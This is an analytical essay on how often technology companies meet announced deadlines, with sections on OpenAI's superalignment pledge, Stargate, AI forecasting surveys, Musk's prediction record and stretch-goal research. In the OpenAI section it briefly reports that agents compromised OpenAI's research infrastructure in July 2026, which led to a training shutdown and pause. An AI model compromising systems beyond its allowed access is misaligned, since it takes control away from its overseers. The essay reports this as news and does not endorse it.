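In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It acknowledged that the goal was extremely ambitious and that success was not guaranteed. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and then have many copies of it work on the harder problems.

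The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers used a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With the best method, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model on language tasks, performing at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This was encouraging because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. But GPT-4 still fell well short of what it could do with correct labels.

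Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year project. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

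Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised amount would soon have been much less than a fifth of its computing, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI has said its computing used about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. As a rough guide, a fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure.

OpenAI continued to study alignment but set no new date for solving it, so the four-year target counts as abandoned. The March 2028 goal still includes the idea of an automated alignment researcher, since OpenAI expects the same system to do safety research. The 2023 plan needed such a researcher before July 2027, so this part has slipped by at least eight months. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

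OpenAI has recently made greater efforts on safety. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, which the company counts in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September.

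OpenAI's account of a further restriction in August shows why a pause is hard to evaluate. Computing for its most advanced models, called Astra, fell by 59% in a week, but teams used the idle machines for other training, which offset about 85% of the drop. Because computing power can be reassigned in this way, a pledge of it for safety means little unless someone can check that the safety team uses it.

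### The Stargate data centres

At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, the investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". They later described the full plan as 10 gigawatts of capacity, about five times the power all of OpenAI's computing used in 2025.

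Musk, who was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, wrote the next day that the partners did not have the money. The venture did start slowly. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had not completed any data-centre deals for it and had reduced their near-term plans to one small site by the end of the year.

Construction went better elsewhere. Oracle was already supplying OpenAI from a large site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI began to use the Stargate name for most of its data-centre projects, regardless of who paid for them. In September 2025, with the first part of Abilene running, the partners named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion.

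Whether Stargate is on track depends on what the name covers. The joint venture announced in January 2025 started slowly and did not immediately lead to anything close to $100 billion of construction. OpenAI still increased its computing capacity more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, much of it through Microsoft and other suppliers. The four-year target runs until January 2029. The fairest measure then will be how many gigawatts are running, because a company can announce a site years before it has the chips, power lines or money for it.

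### What insiders and outsiders expect

Anthropic asked its staff and the American public the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

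A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%, a rate the country has reached only during the Second World War. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

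Staff may expect more of AI because they see it do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff, but only 26% of adults who use AI at work, said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Some of this gap comes from differences between jobs. A programmer and a nurse could give different forecasts of how much of their own work AI will do by 2030, and both be right.

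People who doubt that AI will change the world are also less likely to apply to Anthropic, and many of its employees own shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1 trillion after its public offering. A single answer to an internal poll won't move the share price, so most respondents probably meant what they said. The survey is therefore good evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen.

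Outside experts expect slower change than company leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, since a single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay the date.

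The wording of such surveys can also mislead. Wladawsky-Berger repeats an early finding that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers noticed the difference and the institute corrected its report.

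Outsiders have predicted AI's measurable abilities poorly. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results AI achieved, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

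In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30%. If the chance were the same every year, these forecasts would imply about 10% and 2% per year. It happened within a year. Together with the earlier tests, this suggests that even optimistic experts expected too little, although an unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong.

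Company leaders have made their least accurate predictions about general intelligence, while outsiders have made theirs about tests with definite answers. This may reflect where AI has improved most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of ability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released models trained to reason at length. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Laboratories can check a proof or a program automatically and train a model on the result, but they have no comparable way to check whether an AI system could run a department well.

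### Self-interest and accuracy

AI leaders gain from forecasts of rapid progress, because investors pay more for a company whose product will soon do most office work. That is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory will reach some goal by 2028. If the laboratory would announce the 2028 date whether or not it expected to succeed, the announcement tells her nothing, and her estimate should stay at 30%. If it would make the announcement 90% of the time when the goal is within reach and 60% of the time when it isn't, her estimate should rise to:

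(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

A company with a stake in a forecast can also be the best informed about it. OpenAI's staff could watch unreleased models attempt research tasks months before outsiders could, so they were well placed to set a date for the intern. They have less of an advantage in forecasting something like unemployment in 2030, which depends on thousands of employers and on governments.

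The forecast can also help bring about the result. Investors who believe that more computing will produce an automated researcher pay for the computing, which makes such a researcher more likely. Conditions in AI favour van Lente's cycle because for years models have improved fairly reliably as companies spent more on training them, whereas extra money can't shorten the wait for a launch window to Mars.

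Investors can learn more from what a company does at its own expense. By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. These figures are list prices, not OpenAI's costs, but the company could have used the computing to serve paying customers instead. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. The researchers may well overrate their own company's product, but they also have to deal with its mistakes.

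## How often announced deadlines are met

Famous promises such as Mars landings and robotaxis are a poor guide to how often companies meet their deadlines, because people remember the dramatic promises. A better estimate requires a long list of dated targets, both small and large. Most published lists cover only Musk, who makes many forecasts and attracts people willing to check them.

### The New York Times count

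In June 2026, days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, the New York Times published *Elon Musk Laid Out 602 Goals. We Counted How Many He Hit*. Its reporters, Grind, Ewing and colleagues, in *NYT Analysis*, concluded that he had delivered only a fraction of his goals on time. NDTV gives the percentages, from which the approximate numbers follow:

| Result | Share of the 602 goals | Approximate number |
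|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% | 114 |
| Late or never met | 35% | 211 |
| Could not be verified | 33% | 199 |
| Not yet due | 13% | 78 |

The headline figure was 19%, but the same data support two others:

- Of all goals: 114 / 602 = 19%
- Of goals that were due: 114 / 524 = 22%
- Of goals that were due and could be verified: 114 / 325 = 35%

The first is the hardest to defend as a success rate because it counts a goal for 2030 as a failure in 2026. The second in effect treats every unverifiable goal as missed. The third leaves those goals out, which gives a fair estimate only if Musk met them about as often as the rest. He met between 22% of the goals that were due, if all the unverifiable ones failed, and 60%, if they all succeeded. The best single figure is probably 35%, though it covers only the goals somebody could check.

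According to *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (陈, 2026), the reporters used Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026 and 19 Tesla investor calls held since 2021. They left out interviews and podcasts. This selection excludes many of his dates for Mars and the million robotaxis he promised at a 2019 presentation, unless he repeated them in a post.

陈 also writes that Musk met about 30% of the goals within their deadlines, which conflicts with the 19% in other accounts. The higher figure may include goals he met up to a year late. The reporters used that looser test for SpaceX. According to The Daily Beast, 32% of SpaceX's roughly 150 goals were complete within a year of the target date, and 19% were more than a year late or never met. Excluding the rest, SpaceX met 63% of its goals with a year's grace. That is far higher than 35%, but these figures don't show how much of the difference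 comes from SpaceX and how much from the extra year.

The Times also found that Musk achieved nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015. He announced only 13 that year, according to 魏 (2026), in *馬斯克602項目標承諾 紐時分析僅19％準時達成*, so those nine or ten successes are less than 2% of the 602 goals and have little effect on the low overall rate. The reports say he "completed" them but not whether he did so on time, so some may have been late. In 2020 he announced 27 goals and met fewer than half of them on schedule. In the other years he announced more than 40 on average.

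FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, reported that the number of goals Musk achieved each year had changed little over the past five years, while the number he announced had grown. A company that meets ten goals a year has a success rate of 77% if it announces 13 and 17% if it announces 60. Musk's falling rate may therefore be due more to extra promises than to less work, though an investor who relies on each promise is still worse off.

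### Why other counts differ

Greenberg and M. checked 43 of Musk's predictions in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, written for Clearer Thinking, a site that teaches reasoning skills. Hudson Labs (2026), which makes research software for investors, listed 151 predictions Musk had made about Tesla since February 2019. The satirical site MuskOmeter follows 94 predictions in *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* and lets the public suggest more.

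| Count | What it covers | Due and judged | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grind and colleagues | Posts and Tesla calls, about six companies | About 325 | 35% |
| Greenberg and M. | Any subject, including interviews | 43 | 16% |
| Hudson Labs | Tesla; the first 47 predictions on the list, up to January 2022 | 44 | 18% |
| MuskOmeter | Any subject | 73 | 11% |

Much of the variation comes from what each list includes. Greenberg and M. looked for posts containing words such as "predict" and "will", searched news stories, and asked an AI research tool for predictions of every kind. They excluded trivial predictions and those that Musk could easily make come true. Hudson Labs included some of these. Its eight successes included two announcements of factory sites and the release of test software to a few drivers. The stricter rule would probably exclude these three, along with three misses about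 the date of an investor event, leaving five successes out of 38, or 13%. That is close to the 12% that Greenberg and M. found for Tesla and cars, so the two lists agree better than they first appear to, though both are small.

The search for predictions can bias the result. Greenberg and M. acknowledge that journalists may report Musk's failures more than his successes, which would make failures easier to find. They published an early version, asked readers for missing predictions, and say the replies made no meaningful difference.

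A list of goals that someone else drew up in advance can show a very different success rate. Tesla's 2012 pay plan for Musk had 20 milestones. Fortune (2016) reported that he had already met 12, and Tesla eventually met all but one. The board set these milestones at the start, so nobody could have chosen them for having been missed. But half concerned Tesla's market value, and the plan set no separate deadlines for the cars.

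Credit for late results also changes the score. MuskOmeter records 8 predictions that came true on time, 14 that came true late, 5 that partly came true and 46 that failed, and leaves out 21 still pending. It gives half a point for a late result and, to judge by its total, for a partial one:

(8 + 14 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5) / 73 = 24%

Without half points the score is 11%, and with full credit for late results it is 30%. The score on the Hudson Labs list also depends on how late results are treated. The list counts them as failures, but 13 of the 36 failures among its first 47 predictions came true later. Half credit for those would raise the score from 18% to 33%. An investor who lost money on the delay might prefer the lower figure, while an engineer who wants to know whether Tesla can build things would care more about the higher one.

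Then there are repeated promises. Tesla held its Battery Day in September 2020, after Musk had given three earlier dates for it, and Hudson Labs counts three failures. It also counts three from two days in February 2019, when Musk posted that Tesla would make about 500,000 cars that year and then corrected himself. (He had meant the annual rate at the end of the year, and expected to deliver about 400,000. Both of those forecasts were too high as well.)

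Repetition also affects the Times count, since more than 60 of the 602 goals concerned self-driving. If all 60 were due, verifiable and missed, treating them as one promise would raise the on-time rate from 35% to 43%. Another tracker, described in Elonalysis' *Methodology*, links restated claims for this reason. But merging them completely would hide whether someone who missed one date learned from the mistake when setting the next.

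Judging whether a deadline was met involves decisions that a supporter might dispute. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla's self-driving software would be "feature-complete" that year. Hudson Labs took this to mean driving without supervision and marked it as a failure. A more generous judge could have asked only whether the car had all the promised features. Tesla would have failed that test too, since the first few customers didn't get city driving until October 2020, but in closer cases the choice of test could change the verdict.

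### Small promises and large ones

All these counts give every statement the same weight, so a late software update lowers a company's score as much as a late Mars landing. A company that lands people on Mars on the promised day but delivers nine software updates late scores 10%, though few people would call that a failure.

Marking predictions true or false also gives a narrow miss the same weight as a miss of several years. In January 2020 Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. It delivered 499,550, 450 too few, and Hudson Labs marked the prediction false. That was correct, and the word "comfortably" made the error worse, but the forecast was still close enough to plan around, unlike the forecast of a million robotaxis in the same year.

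Weighting the promises could solve this, but people would disagree about the weights, since a Starlink customer would care more about satellites and a Mars enthusiast more about landings. It is easier to score large and small promises separately. Difficulty also matters, and Greenberg and M. point out that a success rate of 16% might be excellent for very hard predictions and terrible for easy ones. Judging the rate requires knowing how other people do on similar projects.

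### What is normal

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nothing to sell. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their worst-case forecasts averaged 49 days.

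In the 1970s Kahneman himself was part of a team that underestimated how long it would take to write a school course on decision making. Its members guessed between one and a half and two and a half years, but the course took eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He already knew this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

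The team had planned by thinking through the chapters it had to write. The colleague based his or her answer on a reference class, a set of similar past projects whose results can help estimate how a new one will go. Plans like the team's tend to leave out problems nobody has thought of yet, but past results reflect such problems because those teams also got ill, argued and lost their funding.

Some reference classes for larger projects are available:

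| Past projects | Sample | How many met their deadline | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams | 245 | About 20%; on average, building took 44% longer than planned | Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), *Should we build more large dams?* |
| Large projects of many kinds | More than 16,000 | 8.5% met both deadline and budget | Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), *How Big Things Get Done* |
| Crowdfunded design and technology products | 381 | About 25% | Mollick (2014), *The dynamics of crowdfunding* |

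By this standard, Musk's 35%, or even his 16%, is not unusual. Most large projects are late, and so are most gadgets on Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site that Mollick studied. He found that outright failure was much rarer than delay. Only 14 of the 381 projects refunded their backers or apparently gave up.

Technology companies compare less well with dam builders on the length of delays. The average dam takes 44% longer than planned, a relative slip of 0.44. The relative slip was 2 for SpaceX's first crewed flight, more than 2 for Waymo's driverless service, and at least 1.2 for Tesla's deliveries of robots to other companies. The comparison exaggerates the gap because these are prominent cases, while the dam figure is an average that includes projects finished on time. Dams are also a more familiar technology than crewed spacecraft, driverless cars or robots.

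NASA's science missions are a closer comparison, since many need instruments that nobody has built before. The James Webb Space Telescope was an extreme case. In 2008 NASA approved it for launch in 2014, but it flew in December 2021, a delay longer than the planned time from approval to launch. In its 2024 assessment, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NASA's major projects in development were a combined 14.5 years behind schedule, down from 20.9 years in 2023. There were fewer than two dozen projects, and the average delay was well under two years. The total can fall without any project speeding up, because a mission's delay is no longer counted after it launches.

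NASA also makes its promises later and more cautiously than technology companies do. It normally commits to a launch date after a preliminary design review, and its policy is to choose a budget and date it has a 70% chance of meeting. Musk often names a date before there is a design. A fair comparison would use NASA's first public estimates, which have usually been less accurate than its formal commitments.

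Forecasters also get things wrong when they aren't building anything themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most of them about what other people would do within a year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. A forecast that comes true after the year is up counts as a miss.

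The result of any such comparison depends on which past projects are chosen. A date for Mars looks more plausible when compared with the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon within the eight and a half years that President Kennedy had allowed, than with the plans to send people to Mars since the 1950s, none of which has succeeded. But Apollo is a single case, and NASA received about 4% of the US government's budget at the peak, whereas most of the Mars plans were never funded. Since no past project is a good match for the whole journey, it makes more sense to compare each part, such as the new rocket or the first landing, with similar past work, and to treat the whole project as late if any essential part is.

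### Honest optimism or strategic misstatement

A project can run late because its planners misjudged the deadline or because they deliberately set an unrealistic one. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest planners would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and that their errors would shrink as they learned, so the best explanation was that promoters understated costs to get their projects approved.

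The planning fallacy weakens that argument, because people honestly and usually underestimate how long their work will take, even with experience. Many of the students in the thesis research had finished earlier work late and still expected to finish on time.

The way projects are funded can also make them late, even when estimates are unbiased on average. Suppose five honest teams estimate that a job will take three, four, five, six and seven years, and it would take any of them five. Their average estimate is right, but if investors back the team that promises three years, its project will be two years late. The same may be true of founders, since those with the most optimistic honest beliefs attract the most attention.

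Greenberg and M. quote a 2024 post in which Musk wrote that he generally aims for a date he has an even chance of meeting, so half his predictions will be late. They found that 7 of 43 predictions came true on time. If each had an independent 50% chance, the probability of seven or fewer successes would be about one in 220,000. The predictions are not independent, because one problem with self-driving software can delay several of them, but bad luck is still a poor explanation. The Times count is less conclusive because it includes goals whose outcomes could not be verified. Musk would have to have met about three-quarters of those to have met half of all the goals that were due. This is also unlikely, because companies usually publicize their successes.

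So Musk's dates were probably earlier than the ones he described. That doesn't establish that he knew it, since he may be overconfident or may not take much care. Robert Zubrin, the Mars advocate, told the Times that in recent years Musk had become "not too careful about how close his remarks are to the truth". Zubrin knew Musk well, though he strongly disagrees with him about going to the Moon first.

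The best evidence of whether a company believed its announced deadline would be its internal schedule on the day of the announcement. If engineers had told the chief executive that a product needed four more years and he promised it in one, it would be hard to believe he was just optimistic. If the internal schedule also allowed one year, the company was at least working to the date it announced, although managers can impose unrealistic schedules on staff too. Such documents usually become public only in lawsuits.

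Spending is easier to observe than what a company believes. A company that believes it will meet a deadline will order parts, hire installers and lease buildings in time for it. Tesla's reported stockpile of robot bodies without hands in 2025 was a costly mistake, but it suggests that the company was trying to build robots in quantity that year.

Bets are weaker evidence. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet him a million dollars each time and got no reply. A million dollars is little money to Musk, and busy people ignore challenges for many reasons, so his silence proves almost nothing.

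Executives probably know that the dates they give in posts and interviews are optimistic if they give much later ones in contracts and prospectuses, where errors can have legal consequences. Checking this requires forecasts of the same thing made at about the same time. SpaceX met its prospectus target for Starship's first payloads, while Musk has repeatedly missed his dates for Mars, but SpaceX set its target a few months ahead and Musk set his years ahead.

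### Scoring a new announcement

Most of the disputes about these counts would be smaller if someone had agreed on the rules before the results came in. A reader can do that for a single announcement:

1. Save the exact words, the date and any conditions, such as "if regulators approve".
2. Write down what would count as success, in terms that a supporter and a critic would both accept. If that is impossible, mark the promise as not checkable now.
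3. Look for earlier dates for the same result. Keep them together as one goal, measure the slip from the first, and note how often the date has moved.
4. Find a reference class with at least ten or so projects, including failures. Use its success rate as a first estimate of the chance that this promise will be kept on time, and its relative slip to estimate a more likely date.
5. Adjust for what is different about this case, and write down the reason. A working prototype or a signed contract is a good reason, and a persuasive speech is not.
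6. On the due date, record the result as delivered on time, delivered late, replaced, abandoned or not checkable. Ask a second person to judge it without seeing the first answer. Check late goals again every year.
7. After scoring many promises, publish the rate for all goals, for those due, and for those due and checkable. Keep the large goals apart from the small ones.

In December 2026, Musk forecast that Tesla would deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. He first promised this for 2025, so the date has already slipped by two years. Because Musk also runs SpaceX, which is a separate company, a reasonable test of the forecast is whether a company unrelated to Tesla or Musk has paid for at least one robot and has it on site by 31 December 2027.

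Judging by counts of Elon Musk's past predictions, the chance is somewhere between 11% and 35%, and 25% is a sensible starting estimate. Tesla now has a production line and needs to supply only one robot to meet the target, which might justify raising the estimate to 40%. The robot's hands still have unsolved problems, which is a reason to keep the estimate below 50%.

Musk's first forecast of these deliveries had a relative slip of 1.2. If his current forecast slips by the same proportion, the roughly 13 months he has now allowed would become about 29 (13 × 2.2), and the first robot would reach a customer in the spring of 2029. This estimate is weak because it rests on only one earlier promise.

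## Whether very tight deadlines speed up the work

A project can miss a tight deadline and still finish sooner than it would have with a looser one. Suppose a company gives a team two years to build a rocket, and the team takes four. It gives an equally good team eight years to build the same rocket, and that team takes ten. Both teams are two years late, and the first has the worse relative slip, 1 compared with 0.25, but it finishes its rocket six years sooner. If tight deadlines have this effect, a company that misses many of them could still be working quickly.

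The example cannot show whether tight deadlines speed up work, because the time each team takes is an assumption. A real company builds a rocket once, under one deadline, so nobody finds out how long the work would have taken under another. The evidence has to come from people who worked to such deadlines, from experiments and from comparisons between companies.

### The case for an early date

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has defended the company's lateness for years. She told Stanford business students, "We fail on timeline, but that feels like the right fail to make" (Cool, 2022, *Gwynne Shotwell on Aiming High and Taking Big Risks*). She thinks falling short technically would be worse. In a 2018 talk, she called Musk's timelines aggressive but said they made the staff work "better and faster" (Inverse, *SpaceX*). She made a similar case to investors before the 2026 share sale.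 When CNBC asked her when a million people would live on Mars, she guessed 2035 and added that she was "so bad at predicting timelines" (Roytburg, 2026, *Meet Gwynne Shotwell, the engineer-turned-COO who runs SpaceX in platform heels*).

In February 2026, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that work planned for five years will expand to fill the five years, so he looks for the earliest date that has an even chance of being met. This is a version of Parkinson's law. The psychologist Edwin Locke and a colleague tested the law in 1967 and found that people who had more time than they needed for a task worked more slowly. The effect is therefore real for small tasks, but it may not apply to rocket projects that take years.

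Musk's engineers remember a stricter standard than an even chance of finishing on time. Kevin Brogan, an early SpaceX engineer, told Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance that Musk started with the fastest schedule possible if everything went right, then shortened it by assuming that everyone could work harder. Business Insider's *Why Elon Musk sets nearly impossible goals for SpaceX employees* quotes the passage. Even before it was shortened, such a schedule would have had little chance of being met. If a project has ten steps, and each has an independent 80% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten will is about 11%.

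Musk has sometimes described his early dates as misjudgments rather than a method. He told Vance that SpaceX's first dates came from not understanding what it takes to develop a rocket. *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that he told Tesla's shareholders in 2018 that he was "typically optimistic" and was trying to recalibrate. A date meant to hurry people along doesn't need recalibrating, so at least some of the missed dates were probably mistakes.

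Starlink is the best single case for urgency. In June 2018 Musk flew to the project's office near Seattle and fired at least seven senior managers within hours, after disagreements about how fast they were developing and testing the satellites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Under pressure from Musk, SpaceX hustles to launch satellites*. The new managers had until the middle of 2019 to launch a first batch, and SpaceX launched 60 satellites on time, in May 2019. But Musk had changed the managers as well as the pace, so the result can't be attributed to the deadline alone.

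### Difficult goals and impossible ones

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the main theory of goal-setting, which holds that specific, difficult goals lead to better work than easy goals or a request to "do your best". Mento, Steel and Karren cite a 1981 review in which 84% of the studies supported the claim that harder goals raise performance.

However, Locke and Latham say that people must be committed to the goal and able to reach it, and that it must not conflict with their other goals. Much of the research also used simple tasks, such as solving anagrams or saving electricity, and the benefit shrinks as tasks become more complex. In a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning the job. Locke and Latham recommend "learning goals" for work like this. For a new heat shield, that might mean testing five tile designs by June instead of promising a finished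 shield.

A stretch goal fails the ability condition almost by definition, because the people who must meet it don't yet know how. Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011), in *The paradox of stretch goals*, argue that such goals most tempt the organisations least able to bear the risk, because struggling companies want a dramatic recovery and comfortable ones see no need to take the chance. Three of the same researchers later reviewed the evidence in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023). They concluded that stretch goals help only organisations with both strong recent results and spare resources, and tend to demotivate people elsewhere. About half the respondents to their national survey said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year.

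SpaceX met neither condition in the summer of 2008. It had lost all three of the rockets it had launched, and Musk believed it could pay for only one more launch, though Shotwell thought it could pay for two. The fourth rocket reached orbit. One success doesn't refute advice about odds, but it explains why people inside SpaceX might distrust that advice. The company now has a strong record and the money from its share sale, so missing an impossible target is much less likely to ruin it.

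### A higher average or a wider spread

*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants ran a start-up airline for ten simulated years. Each quarter they decided how many aircraft to order, how many people to hire and what fares to charge. If they expanded faster than they could train staff, service got worse and passengers left. The researchers randomly gave some participants a moderate goal for total profit, which half the people in earlier trials had reached, and others a stretch goal that only a tenth had reached. For participants who were managers, the goals were $60 million and $315 million. Everyone played three rounds, and only the third counted.

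The first experiment involved 39 teams of two or three managers on an executive business course. The second involved 59 students who worked alone and earned small bonuses for hitting their targets. In the table, the standard deviation measures how far results typically lay from the average.

| Participants and goal | Average profit ($ million) | Median profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
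| Managers, moderate | 120 | 112 | 113 |
| Managers, stretch | 144 | 6 | 219 |
| Students, moderate | 149 | 138 | 115 |
| Students, stretch | 362 | 185 | 527 |

Only 19% of the manager teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached them. Some of the rest went bankrupt, and many settled for less. Before the first round, students with stretch goals were about as committed to them as the other students were to theirs. By the third, commitment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale among students with stretch goals and risen slightly among the others.

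Gary and colleagues found no reliable difference in the average or the median, but the stretch goals clearly widened the spread of results. The first finding is less certain than the second because the samples were small and the students' average more than doubled, so the experiment could have missed a real gain. It also measured profit after a fixed time, whereas with a deadline the result is fixed and the time varies.

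Whether a wider spread is good depends on how the pieces of a project fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relaxed schedule always produces a new rocket part in six years, while a tight one produces it in three years or nine, with equal chances. The average is six years either way. Now suppose two teams work independently under the tight schedule:

- If they are rivals building the same part, the company can use whichever version comes first. The average wait is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 years.
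- If they are building two parts that the rocket needs, the company must wait for the slower one. The average wait is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.5 years.

Gary told UNSW BusinessThink, in *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, that aggressive targets make sense for a venture capital firm that needs one company in ten to pay off, but probably not for a family with most of its wealth in one business. A Mars mission is mostly like the family's situation, since no one will get there unless refuelling, the heat shield and the landing method all work.

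### One date for engineers and another for the public

The gas argument is about the people doing the work, so it is a reason to set a tight private deadline, but not to give investors or customers the same date. Musk told Vance that a company should promise outsiders a date with some margin and hold itself to an earlier one so that it has a chance of keeping the promise.

Tesla told its Model 3 parts suppliers and staff to be ready by 1 July 2017, earlier than the dates it gave investors and customers. Tesla (2016) told investors to expect volume production in late 2017. According to Tesla Updates (2016), Musk told prospective customers that they would very probably get a car in 2018 if they ordered soon. Setting the suppliers' date early was sensible because one missing part can stop the whole line.

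But Musk also announced the private July deadline to analysts. Electrek's *Tesla sets July 1st 2017 as deadline for Model 3 parts* reports that he called it "impossible" and estimated that Tesla could still build 100,000 to 200,000 of the cars in the second half of 2017. It built about 2,700 in those six months. Tesla came closest to meeting the date it gave customers, which had the most margin. It delivered roughly 145,000 Model 3s in 2018, although buyers of the promised $35,000 version had to wait until 2019.

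Tight private deadlines can also make public ones less accurate. SpaceX employees told Vance that they gave Musk the dates he wanted to hear. He passed these dates on to customers, who later called, angry that their launches were late. Musk replied that delays are normal in aerospace. Published counts of his forecasts suggest that his public dates rarely included the margin he described to Vance.

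Unlike a private date, a public one can attract money and allies, and embarrass a chief executive who lets the schedule slip. But these benefits come from support and attention, and a later public date might attract nearly as much of both. Public targets can also distort the work. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which companies that reported quarterly earnings to investors more often were more likely to meet analysts' expectations but spent less on research.

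NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, shows that a team can hurry without a bold public promise. NASA had formally committed to launching it by September 2025, but the engineers worked towards October 2024 and launched it that month. The earlier date was public too, but NASA would have kept its formal commitment even if the engineers had missed that date by several months. The engineers also had to meet a launch window, which is harder to ignore than a manager's deadline.

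### SpaceX and Blue Origin

Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000. Its motto is Latin for "step by step, ferociously". The company also wants to make spaceflight cheap enough for many people to live beyond Earth, but it told the public very little in its first decade.

| | SpaceX | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2002 | 2000 |
| First reached orbit | September 2008 | January 2025 |
| First upright landing of a booster after a flight to space | December 2015, on an orbital launch | November 2015, on a flight that went up and straight back down |
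| Large rocket presented in September 2016 | Starship: promised for 2022, in orbit September 2026 | New Glenn: promised by 2020, in orbit January 2025 |
| Orbital launches in 2025 | About 165 | 2 |

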